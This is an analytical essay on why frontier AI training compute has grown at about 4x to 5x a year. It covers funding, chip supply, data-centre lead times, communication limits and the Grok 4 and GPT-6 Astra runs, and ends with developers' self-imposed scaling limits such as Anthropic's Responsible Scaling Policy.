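OpenAI's recent figures are less reliable. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources in late September, and only weeks earlier other reports put the figure at just over $40 billion. Either figure would be at least double the late-2025 one. Investors have responded to this growth. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) gives the company's March valuation as $852 billion, well below the $1.4 trillion it now seeks. If the $70 billion is right, the $30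 billion in new funding would equal about five months of revenue. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic needed more money from investors than it earned from customers.

Announced plans are much larger relative to revenue. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme with several partners, has a headline figure of $500 billion, about 135 times OpenAI's 2024 revenue. But the partners share the cost and spread it over several years, so they can slow or cancel most of the spending if revenue is lower than expected.

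### Developers with a parent company

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams don't have to convince outside investors before each new model, because their parent companies can pay for training runs out of their large advertising profits. These companies can also survive an expensive failure. Meta kept spending after its Behemoth model failed, whereas a similar failure might have prevented an independent developer from raising its next funding round.

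If funding rounds were what kept growth smooth, these companies' training compute should have grown faster than other developers'. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Google's grew at about the same rate as OpenAI's up to 2024. Meta's grew faster, though Meta was also catching up. Google could easily have afforded several times the hardware behind GPT-4, but its largest known model of 2023 used only a little over twice GPT-4's compute.

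Cautious outside investors therefore can't be the main reason Google scaled up gradually in those years. The reasons Hassabis gave, limited space in one data centre and the need to adjust the recipe, had little to do with money. A parent company does ration chips, since those it gives to a training run can't be used for its own products or its cloud customers. But this would affect the size of a run at a given time more than how steadily runs grow.

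Independent developers have partly adopted the same arrangement. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three investors also rent out computing capacity. A cloud company can plan further ahead than its tenant because it can rent the same building to someone else if the tenant fails. This protects it against one developer's mistakes, but not against a fall in overall demand for AI.

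Spending has also grown so much since 2023 that even developers' parent companies have to think about returns. Ten times the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 would be about $7 trillion, and Altman's request for that amount met with disbelief.

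## Chip supply, construction times and growth to 2030

A developer with unlimited money would still have to wait for chips, buildings and power. To train a model with as much compute as Grok 4 in 2021, OpenAI would have needed about 600,000 A100s, assuming it used them as efficiently and for as long as it later did for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold between 750,000 and 1.7 million A100s in 2021 and 2022 combined, so this one run would have used between about a third and four fifths of them.

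Offering more money for AI chips doesn't quickly increase their supply. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, but its shipments of data-centre chips reportedly rose only from 2.64 million to 3.76 million, so much of the extra money probably went on newer, more expensive chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, was short of packaging capacity. Packaging joins a processor to its high-speed memory, and a new packaging plant needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. The memory was also scarce, and in 2024 its makers had sold almost all of their supply until 2026.

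### How long an expansion takes

Lead time is the time between deciding to add computing capacity and using it. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how lead time grows with the size of the investment.

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
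| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips within days, enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger orders go into a queue, and Meta took six months to add 10,000 A100s to one cluster. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years because the machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive and then have to be installed and tuned. A new factory takes roughly three years to build in the United States, and permits can add more time.

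From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises by about four orders of magnitude and lead time by four to five years. Epoch AI therefore uses the rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time.

These lead times do not explain well why growth was smooth before about 2020. The hardware cost of developing GPT-3 was only about $4 million, so OpenAI could have rented several times as much hardware at short notice. Even the $800 million of hardware behind GPT-4 falls in the six-month row. Lead times do rule out the very large jumps. At $15,000 each, the 600,000 A100s would have cost $9 billion, close to the figure in the row for very large data centres, and Nvidia would also have had to supply that many chips.

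### From 2030 to 2035

Epoch AI applied the rule to OpenAI, which had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth $1 trillion after 5.3 years, in late 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035.

Epoch AI's estimated delay is as long as five years because it assumes that investors wait to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion in a single expansion would add less than two years, since that is 1.8 orders of magnitude and each adds a year of lead time. The five-year figure matches a simple calculation in which OpenAI expands in rounds of 2.2x, and each round takes a year plus the lead time added since 2025. The extra time over all the rounds totals four to six years, depending on whether the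 lead time reflects the size at the start or the end of a round.

The estimated delay is sensitive to how much lead time each tenfold increase adds. Epoch AI thinks this could plausibly be as little as four months, which would cut the delay to about a year and a half.

It also depends on companies waiting between rounds, which they often don't do. Epoch AI's records of Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana begin in December 2024, before Meta's smaller Prometheus site had any chips running. If a company orders the next stage without waiting for results from the last, a longer lead time delays each delivery, but the delays don't add up. The trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive around the end of 2032.

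### Has the slowdown appeared?

The best-known exception to these lead times is the first Colossus data centre, which xAI built in 122 days with over 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI considers one to two years typical for a data centre of that size, but acknowledges that enough money and political will might shorten other projects too.

Colossus 2 took longer to build than the original Colossus. Epoch AI measures data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their total peak speed. Its records for Colossus 2 start at zero in late February 2025, and in June 2026 it expected the site to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents that July. That is about 16 months for 11 times the computing power of the original, or one extra year for slightly more than a tenfold increase. This closely matches the rule, but the evidence comes from a single company. xAI was also somewhat behind an earlier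 forecast in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which put Colossus 2 at 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

Other companies have built large sites a little faster than the table suggests. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt data centre can take two years or less to build, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI tracks. However, Epoch AI counts from the start of land clearing or construction, which leaves out time spent on planning, permits and early orders. Hyperion may also be ahead of schedule. The 2025 essay gave a date of late 2029 or 2030, while Epoch AI's 2026 data gives 2028.

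The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. When Epoch AI randomly varied the uncertain inputs, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. According to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, an earlier Epoch AI study of 500 systems found a doubling every nine months. Growth has, if anything, sped up.

Growth looks slower over the next two years. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and expects Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2028. By these figures, the capacity of the largest site grew about 4x a year up to July 2026 and would grow only 2.2x a year from then until Hyperion opens. Growth of 3.3x a year would have produced a site of about 5 million H100-equivalents by then, though Epoch AI describes the later sites as a return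 to trend. Other companies are also catching up with xAI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts in November, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824.

Spending growth has not slowed so far. If each round of expansion had lengthened as Epoch AI's rule implies, OpenAI's growth would have fallen from 2.2x to about 2x in the first year. Instead, its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The power capacity of its data centres tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. OpenAI forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow by an average of 2.5x a year from the end of 2025. A slowdown may therefore be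 coming, but a milder one than the essay predicted.

Some of the recent growth required no new construction. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 gave Anthropic about 300,000 H100-equivalents without the wait for a new data centre, but renting it didn't increase the world's total computing capacity. Such deals are limited by how much capacity other companies are willing to give up, and the hourly price of renting a chip had already risen by about 30% that year.

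### Taking a larger share

A training run uses only part of its developer's compute stock, and the developer has only part of the world's chips. Either share can rise for a while, so the largest run can grow faster than the supply of chips.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 4x to 5x |
| OpenAI's compute, 2024 and 2025 | about 4x |
| Computing power of the largest site, since August 2024 | 3.3x |
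| World's AI compute, 2025 | about 3x |
| Power capacity of the largest site, since mid-2024 | 2.3x |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025 that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that one frontier training run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasts. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis put the practical maximum at about 26%, on the assumption that the best-equipped company has a third of the capacity and gives 80% of that to one run. The share could therefore rise about tenfold. If training compute grows 5x a year and world capacity 2.3x, as *AI in 2030* projects, this room lasts three years. With world capacity tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it lasts about four and a half. (Longer runs would stretch it further, because they add FLOP without needing more chips at once.)

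The companies' shares of the world's AI compute are already fairly large. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%, or 20% to 30% with xAI included. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The number of chips waiting to be installed is also uncertain. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million may have been running.

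If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their capacity every year while world compute triples, their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Long before that, the two would have to outbid companies that hold chips under multi-year contracts.

Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chip supply, their compute can grow only as fast as that supply. Epoch AI calculates that growth of 4x a year would then require capital spending on AI to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which it thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. An August 2026 study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. But a June analysis in the same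 index projected that capital spending at five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow.

### Communication between chips

A developer that has enough chips still has to make them work together. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. Adding chips leaves each one with less arithmetic but more data to exchange. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that in a three-month run of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic and much of the hardware sits idle.

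At around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP there is a harder limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Even a tiny message takes time to arrive, and a large model has to send many of them one after another:

largest model ≈ (length of run × tokens per batch) / (80 × layers × delay per message)

The 80 in the formula is 20 training tokens per parameter times four exchanges per layer. With a three-month run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds per exchange, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips doesn't raise this limit, because no term in the formula depends on the number of chips.

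Larger batches reduce the number of training steps a model needs, but beyond some size they improve the model less and less. Epoch AI cites a finding that useful batch sizes grow faster with the amount of training data than it had assumed. If this holds, efficiency starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Grok 4 was trained with one-fortieth of even the lower figure, so communication limits of this kind probably did little to keep past growth smooth. If training compute grew 4x to 5x a year from Grok 4, a developer would reach the lower figure in late 2027 or early 2028.

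Training across several sites avoids the limits on space and power at any one site. Distance alone isn't a serious obstacle. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop joining data centres across the United States, where combining results takes at least 0.11 seconds. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP if each batch has 60 million tokens.

The amount of data sent between sites is a bigger problem. With a single modern network switch at each site, exchanging the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters takes about five seconds, which lowers the largest possible run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can install more switches and fibre, which cost little compared with the chips. Epoch AI expects connections to be good enough by 2030 for a run of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

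Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, though it isn't clear how far apart they were. In June 2026 Epoch AI said that clusters joining separate campuses were still uncommon and had been demonstrated only below frontier scale. Hassabis gave the limit on what fits in one data centre as a reason for gradual scaling. That limit will matter much less if clusters across campuses become routine.

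### How large runs could be by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow on its own.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
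| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

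The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much arithmetic per watt by 2030, a switch to a number format with fewer digits to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama did, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI projected that AI data centres in the United States would have 30 gigawatts, of which one run could use 26%, or 8 gigawatts. In a later paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, so supply may barely meet demand or fall short of it.

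Developers could pay for more power stations, and electricity would still cost less than the chips. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build. But new transmission lines typically take about ten years, and the average American power plant recently waited five years for a grid connection.

The 2024 analysis leaves open whether anyone will pay for such a run. It treats supply as a limit that the trend hasn't yet reached, which implies that something else, presumably spending, determined how fast compute grew in the past. It also incorporates the argument for waiting by assuming that runs will last no more than nine months.

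*AI in 2030* largely keeps the same projection. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, or 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the 2025 model is Grok 4. The chips for such a run would cost about $200 billion. According to the report, growth is exponential because each year's increase is proportional to the current level. It also notes that the leading developers' revenue has been tripling every year. It therefore assumes that investment will keep following returns and that supply will keep up.

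This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's essay on lead times, published the same year. On the essay's slower path, OpenAI's whole compute stock would not be worth $200 billion until about late 2030, and OpenAI would have to use nearly all of it for one run. The essay assumes that past growth was fast because developers could expand quickly and see the returns soon, and that longer lead times will make each decision slower.

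### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown would affect what AI can do. It uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

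In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on methods, and researchers improve methods by running experiments, which also need compute. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates, from which they derive:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon's doubling time also doubles, from seven months to 14.

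As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the high end. They inferred many of the horizons from other test scores instead of measuring them, and don't consider the evidence decisive. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a reason to expect this pattern. If a model must get every step of a task right, halving its error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it can finish, and error rates tend to fall as a power of compute.

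Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth continues at nearly the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as the levelling off suggests, the delays become longer.

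This projection assumes that budgets determine compute. Whitfill and colleagues convert OpenAI's planned spending into FLOP using the historical rate of improvement in FLOP per dollar, so a shortage of chips or power would add to the delay. They also assume that research is limited mainly by compute for experiments, not by human or AI labour, so in their model AI systems cannot speed up AI research without more chips. If the model also lets human researchers contribute to progress, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

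These dates already look too late. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the length of tasks models can do has doubled every 89 days since 2024, less than half the seven months Whitfill and colleagues started from. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, no faster than the long-run growth in training compute. Something other than compute growth has probably been lengthening these tasks, perhaps the shift towards reinforcement learning. A slowdown in compute growth need not slow that part of the progress at the same rate.

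## Departures from the trend and what they show about its causes

The explanations are hard to tell apart while training compute grows at its usual rate, because caution about new recipes, the benefit of waiting, hesitant investors and slow chip deliveries could each produce growth of 4x to 5x a year. The explanations differ in when they would lead us to expect a developer to depart from this trend.

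| What holds developers to the trend | They should rise above it when | They should fall below it when |
|---|---|---|
| Limited knowledge of how to train larger models | failure is cheap, or rivals have already trained models that large | the recipe changes |
| The benefit of waiting | chips and methods stop improving | a much cheaper method appears |
| Investors' and managers' confidence | money arrives ahead of revenue | a model disappoints customers |
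| Chips and data centres | capacity stands idle | capacity runs out or arrives late |
| Deliberate restraint | the restraint ends and they catch up | safety worries arise, although they have the money and chips |

Real cases seldom test one row alone. A company that is short of chips, for instance, has more reason to look for cheaper methods.

### AlphaGo's games against itself

The most extreme departure was upward, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, half as much as GPT-3 used two and a half years later. Extending growth of 4.2x a year backwards from GPT-3 gives about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP for October 2017, so AlphaGo Zero used about 20 times as much compute as the trend would predict.

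Most of this compute went into simulating games to generate training data, as Epoch AI notes. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, and looked ahead about 1,600 times before each move. DeepMind's 2017 paper on the system reports that the longer of its two training runs produced 29 million games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that required:

29 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 evaluations ≈ 9 × 10¹² forward passes

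DeepMind then adjusted the network's parameters using about 6.3 billion positions. Each position took roughly as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so the total was equivalent to about 2 × 10¹⁰ forward passes. Playing the games therefore took almost 500 times as much arithmetic as learning from them.

Epoch AI's current list puts AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, probably because it leaves out the compute used to generate the self-play games. By that count, AlphaGo Zero used about a tenth of the compute of Google's 2016 translation model and isn't an outlier.

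Epoch AI left both systems out of its preferred 2024 estimate because it considers them "non-central examples of modern machine learning". That is reasonable for forecasting language models, but it removes the clearest case of a developer jumping ahead of the trend, which matters for explaining why developers usually don't.

DeepMind had unusual advantages. Its owner, Google, made its own AI chips and could pay for the work without outside investors. Self-play is also easy to split across many chips, because separate games don't need to exchange data at every step. Every game of Go has a clear winner, so DeepMind could measure progress during training and stop early if there was none. At least one company in 2017 could therefore train a model with compute far above the trend when it had a task that suited the extra compute. A lack of money or chips can't explain why Google's other models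 were so much smaller.

### The slowdown around 2018

Around 2018, growth in frontier training compute slowed from well over 5x a year to about 4x. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that developers had been using up a "compute overhang", meaning that their earlier experiments had been small compared with the computing power available. Once they saw that deep learning improved with size, they could expand quickly by joining graphics chips into small but growing clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get.

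The threshold is plausible. Nvidia's P100, a leading chip of 2016, has a peak speed of about 10¹³ FLOP/s in the 32-bit format common at the time. At a third of that speed, a run of 10²² FLOP needs almost 1,200 chips running for a month, while a run of 10²⁰ FLOP needs 12. Many university groups could get 12 chips, but few organisations could spare 1,200. AlphaGo Zero used well over the threshold amount of compute, though its self-play needed less communication between chips than an ordinary training run.

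Language models followed a similar path a little later. Their training compute grew about twice as fast as that of notable models in general from mid-2017, then slowed around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. This fits an overhang, but it fits learning from others equally well, since developers of language models could see that larger runs worked elsewhere. A 2023 analysis by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University also found a slowdown after about 2017, but it used Epoch AI's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

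Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a second overhang, in manufacturing. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch much of that production to AI. By the article's count, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That is about 5x a year, close to the growth rate of training compute.

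A surge in chip supply in 2023 did not lift the largest training runs above the trend, which suggests that supply does not set the pace directly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of newly added AI chips grew roughly sixfold that year, compared with about 2.5x a year since 2024. Yet Gemini Ultra only doubled the record at the end of 2023, and Grok 3, released in February 2025, returned to the trend but did not exceed it. The time needed to build data centres can explain a delay, but the largest runs did not rise above the trend later either. Developers used much of the new capacity to serve customers and run experiments.

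### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best-known model to fall below the trend. It would have needed at least 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the hundredfold increases between earlier GPT generations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

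A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken a very large share of OpenAI's chips. Josh You told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 for the run. The hardware formula gives a higher figure. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit format, so at one-third utilisation for 95 days, as with GPT-4:

10²⁷ FLOP / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 1/3 × 8.2 million seconds) ≈ 370,000 chips

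OpenAI could have managed with 200,000 chips only by running for almost six months, using the chips more efficiently or switching to a number format with fewer digits. Transformer cites one estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers, which would leave about 280,000 chips for everything else. The run would have needed at least 70% of those chips, and possibly more than all of them. Josh You thought that tying up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". A full hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4 would have needed around 800,000 chips.

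He also calculated that continuing the old pattern in the long run, with a hundredfold larger model every two years, would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. A hundredfold larger model every three years might be feasible. That would require growth of about fivefold a year, which is close to the industry's actual trend.

OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In late 2024 they found new methods of training models to reason before answering, which made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million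 of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is rough and depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and gained from both the methods and the scale, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model is slower and more expensive to test, and developers have to prepare suitable training tasks first. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that influenced the decision.

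The episode is good evidence for the argument about waiting, because OpenAI put off its larger run when a new method suddenly made it possible to reach a given level of performance with far less compute. It also fits Hassabis's argument about recipes, since OpenAI developed the new method on a smaller model. Lack of money is a poor explanation, because OpenAI was nearly doubling its spending on research compute that year.

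Other companies made similar choices. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. At 4.2x a year, the compute of the largest models would have grown 36-fold in that time, so most of the best models were far from the largest. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, also attributes this to cheaper gains from other parts of training, and finds no sign that pretraining had stopped working. It extrapolates from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected from its extra pretraining compute.

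Developers couldn't rely for long on post-training that used little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to match it in eight months. Tripling post-training compute at that point would double the total for the run. Epoch AI therefore expected growth in total training compute to resume, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

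### What xAI got for the largest run

Grok 4 fits the trend in training compute, but not in what xAI got for that compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. It scaled these figures up from what is known about Grok 3, using xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Epoch AI calculated the cost both from rental prices and from depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million each time. This agreement doesn't help confirm the size of the run, because both calculations use the same chip-hours.

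The published figures for Grok 4 are not fully consistent. Spreading 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 246 million H100-hours gives 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, or 57% of the 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range of 30% to 50%. At 40%, the same chip-hours would yield 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. xAI may have used a faster number format for part of the run, or the estimate for Grok 4 may be somewhat high.

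If the estimate is right, xAI used at least 2.4 times as much compute as OpenAI did for GPT-5, without gaining a clear lead in ability. With methods improving threefold a year, a gap of that size means being about ten months behind in methods. Lohn told Transformer, "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," and said that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

So a company with enough money and chips could set a compute record with weaker methods than its rivals, but it gained little from the record. This may help explain why no rival seems to have rushed to beat it. Second Thoughts counts only five companies able to pay for a leading model, and judges that three of them are getting poor results for their money. But xAI was founded only in 2023, and roughly catching up with the leaders in two years may have been worth $490 million to it.

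### Counting reinforcement learning

When xAI launched Grok 4, it indicated that the model had the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3 and that the extra compute went into reinforcement learning. If so, Epoch AI's estimates imply that reinforcement learning used about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 30% of the total. A chart of pretraining compute alone would show no new record for Grok 4.

Counting reinforcement learning has changed the long-run trend only modestly so far. If a developer uses as much compute for it as for pretraining, the total doubles, the equivalent of about six months of growth at 4.2x a year. Once the split between the two stabilizes, the total grows at the same rate as before. The effect would be much larger if reinforcement learning came to dominate the total, as self-play did in AlphaGo Zero.

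FLOP counts also understate how much of a developer's resources reinforcement learning uses. The model generates its practice answers one token at a time, and the chips are idle for much of that time while data arrives from memory. A month of reinforcement learning can therefore cost as much as a month of pretraining on the same chips while adding far fewer FLOP.

Epoch AI points out that a large model could generate text for training a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's training compute should then count toward the smaller model's total. Outsiders don't know whether GPT-4.5 helped train GPT-5 in this way. If it did, counting its compute would make GPT-5's total higher than GPT-4.5's instead of lower.

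### The 2026 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the company's largest training run, with more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If "largest" refers to FLOP, Astra used more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI had predicted GPT-6 would. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions major investments in pretraining and reinforcement learning but gives no compute figure.

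The number of chips allows a rough estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were from the Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 3.7 million such chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. That calculation uses the chips' 8-bit speed, which is twice their 16-bit speed. Scaling it down to 100,000 chips gives:

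| Length of run | 16-bit format | 8-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100 days | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 200 days | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

If training compute had grown 4x a year since GPT-3, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. At 5x a year, it would have reached about 7 × 10²⁷. Astra therefore probably used more compute than Grok 4 but less than the trend predicts. A 100-day run would be below the 4x line by a factor of 1.3 to 3, which is an ordinary deviation for a frontier model. The 14 months between Grok 4 and Astra are also about as long as the gap between Gemini Ultra and Grok 3, so Astra alone doesn't establish that growth has slowed.

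A shortage of chips explains only part of the delay. At the rate Lee calculated for late 2025, Microsoft's Atlanta site could have completed about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, so the hardware for a run of roughly Astra's size existed well before Astra came out. Using it would have meant giving up other work, and developers may not yet have had a training recipe that justified doing so.

PC Gamer reports that OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 chips online. If they are the same kind, they could do 3 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about where the 4x trend line will be in the first half of 2027. Josh You had expected the first run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, and Astra may have arrived a little earlier.

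Even less is known about other models. Epoch AI had projected from past trends that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but developers disclose too little for outsiders to check this. Models have continued to become more capable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November 2026, against 169 for Astra. Bogaart and colleagues note that this was above the earlier trend. But a higher score could come from more compute or better methods, so it doesn't show how much compute was used.

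### Limits that developers set for themselves

A developer may also limit training compute because it worries about what a larger model could do. On the chart, this looks the same as a shortage of chips, so evidence of the cause has to come from what companies say and do.

In February 2023, shortly before GPT-4 came out, Sam Altman published the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* on OpenAI's website. He wrote that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. He didn't specify a rate or a date, and OpenAI didn't promise to slow down on its own. The record for training compute rose about 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

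Later that year Anthropic adopted a more specific rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even midway through training, and also every three months. If a model proved too dangerous for the existing safeguards, Anthropic had to pause until it had better ones. The next version, in 2024, kept the fourfold threshold but allowed up to six months between tests. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause and replaced the policy with one built around safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

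A test at every fourfold increase in effective compute limits the size of each unexamined step, much like Hassabis's rule, but needn't slow growth much. If compute grows 4.2x a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows about 12.6x a year and quadruples every six or seven months. If Anthropic stopped all training for two weeks at each test, it would lose a little under four weeks a year, and compute growth would fall from 4.2x to about 3.8x. Outsiders couldn't detect a difference that small. A failed test could have caused a much longer stop.

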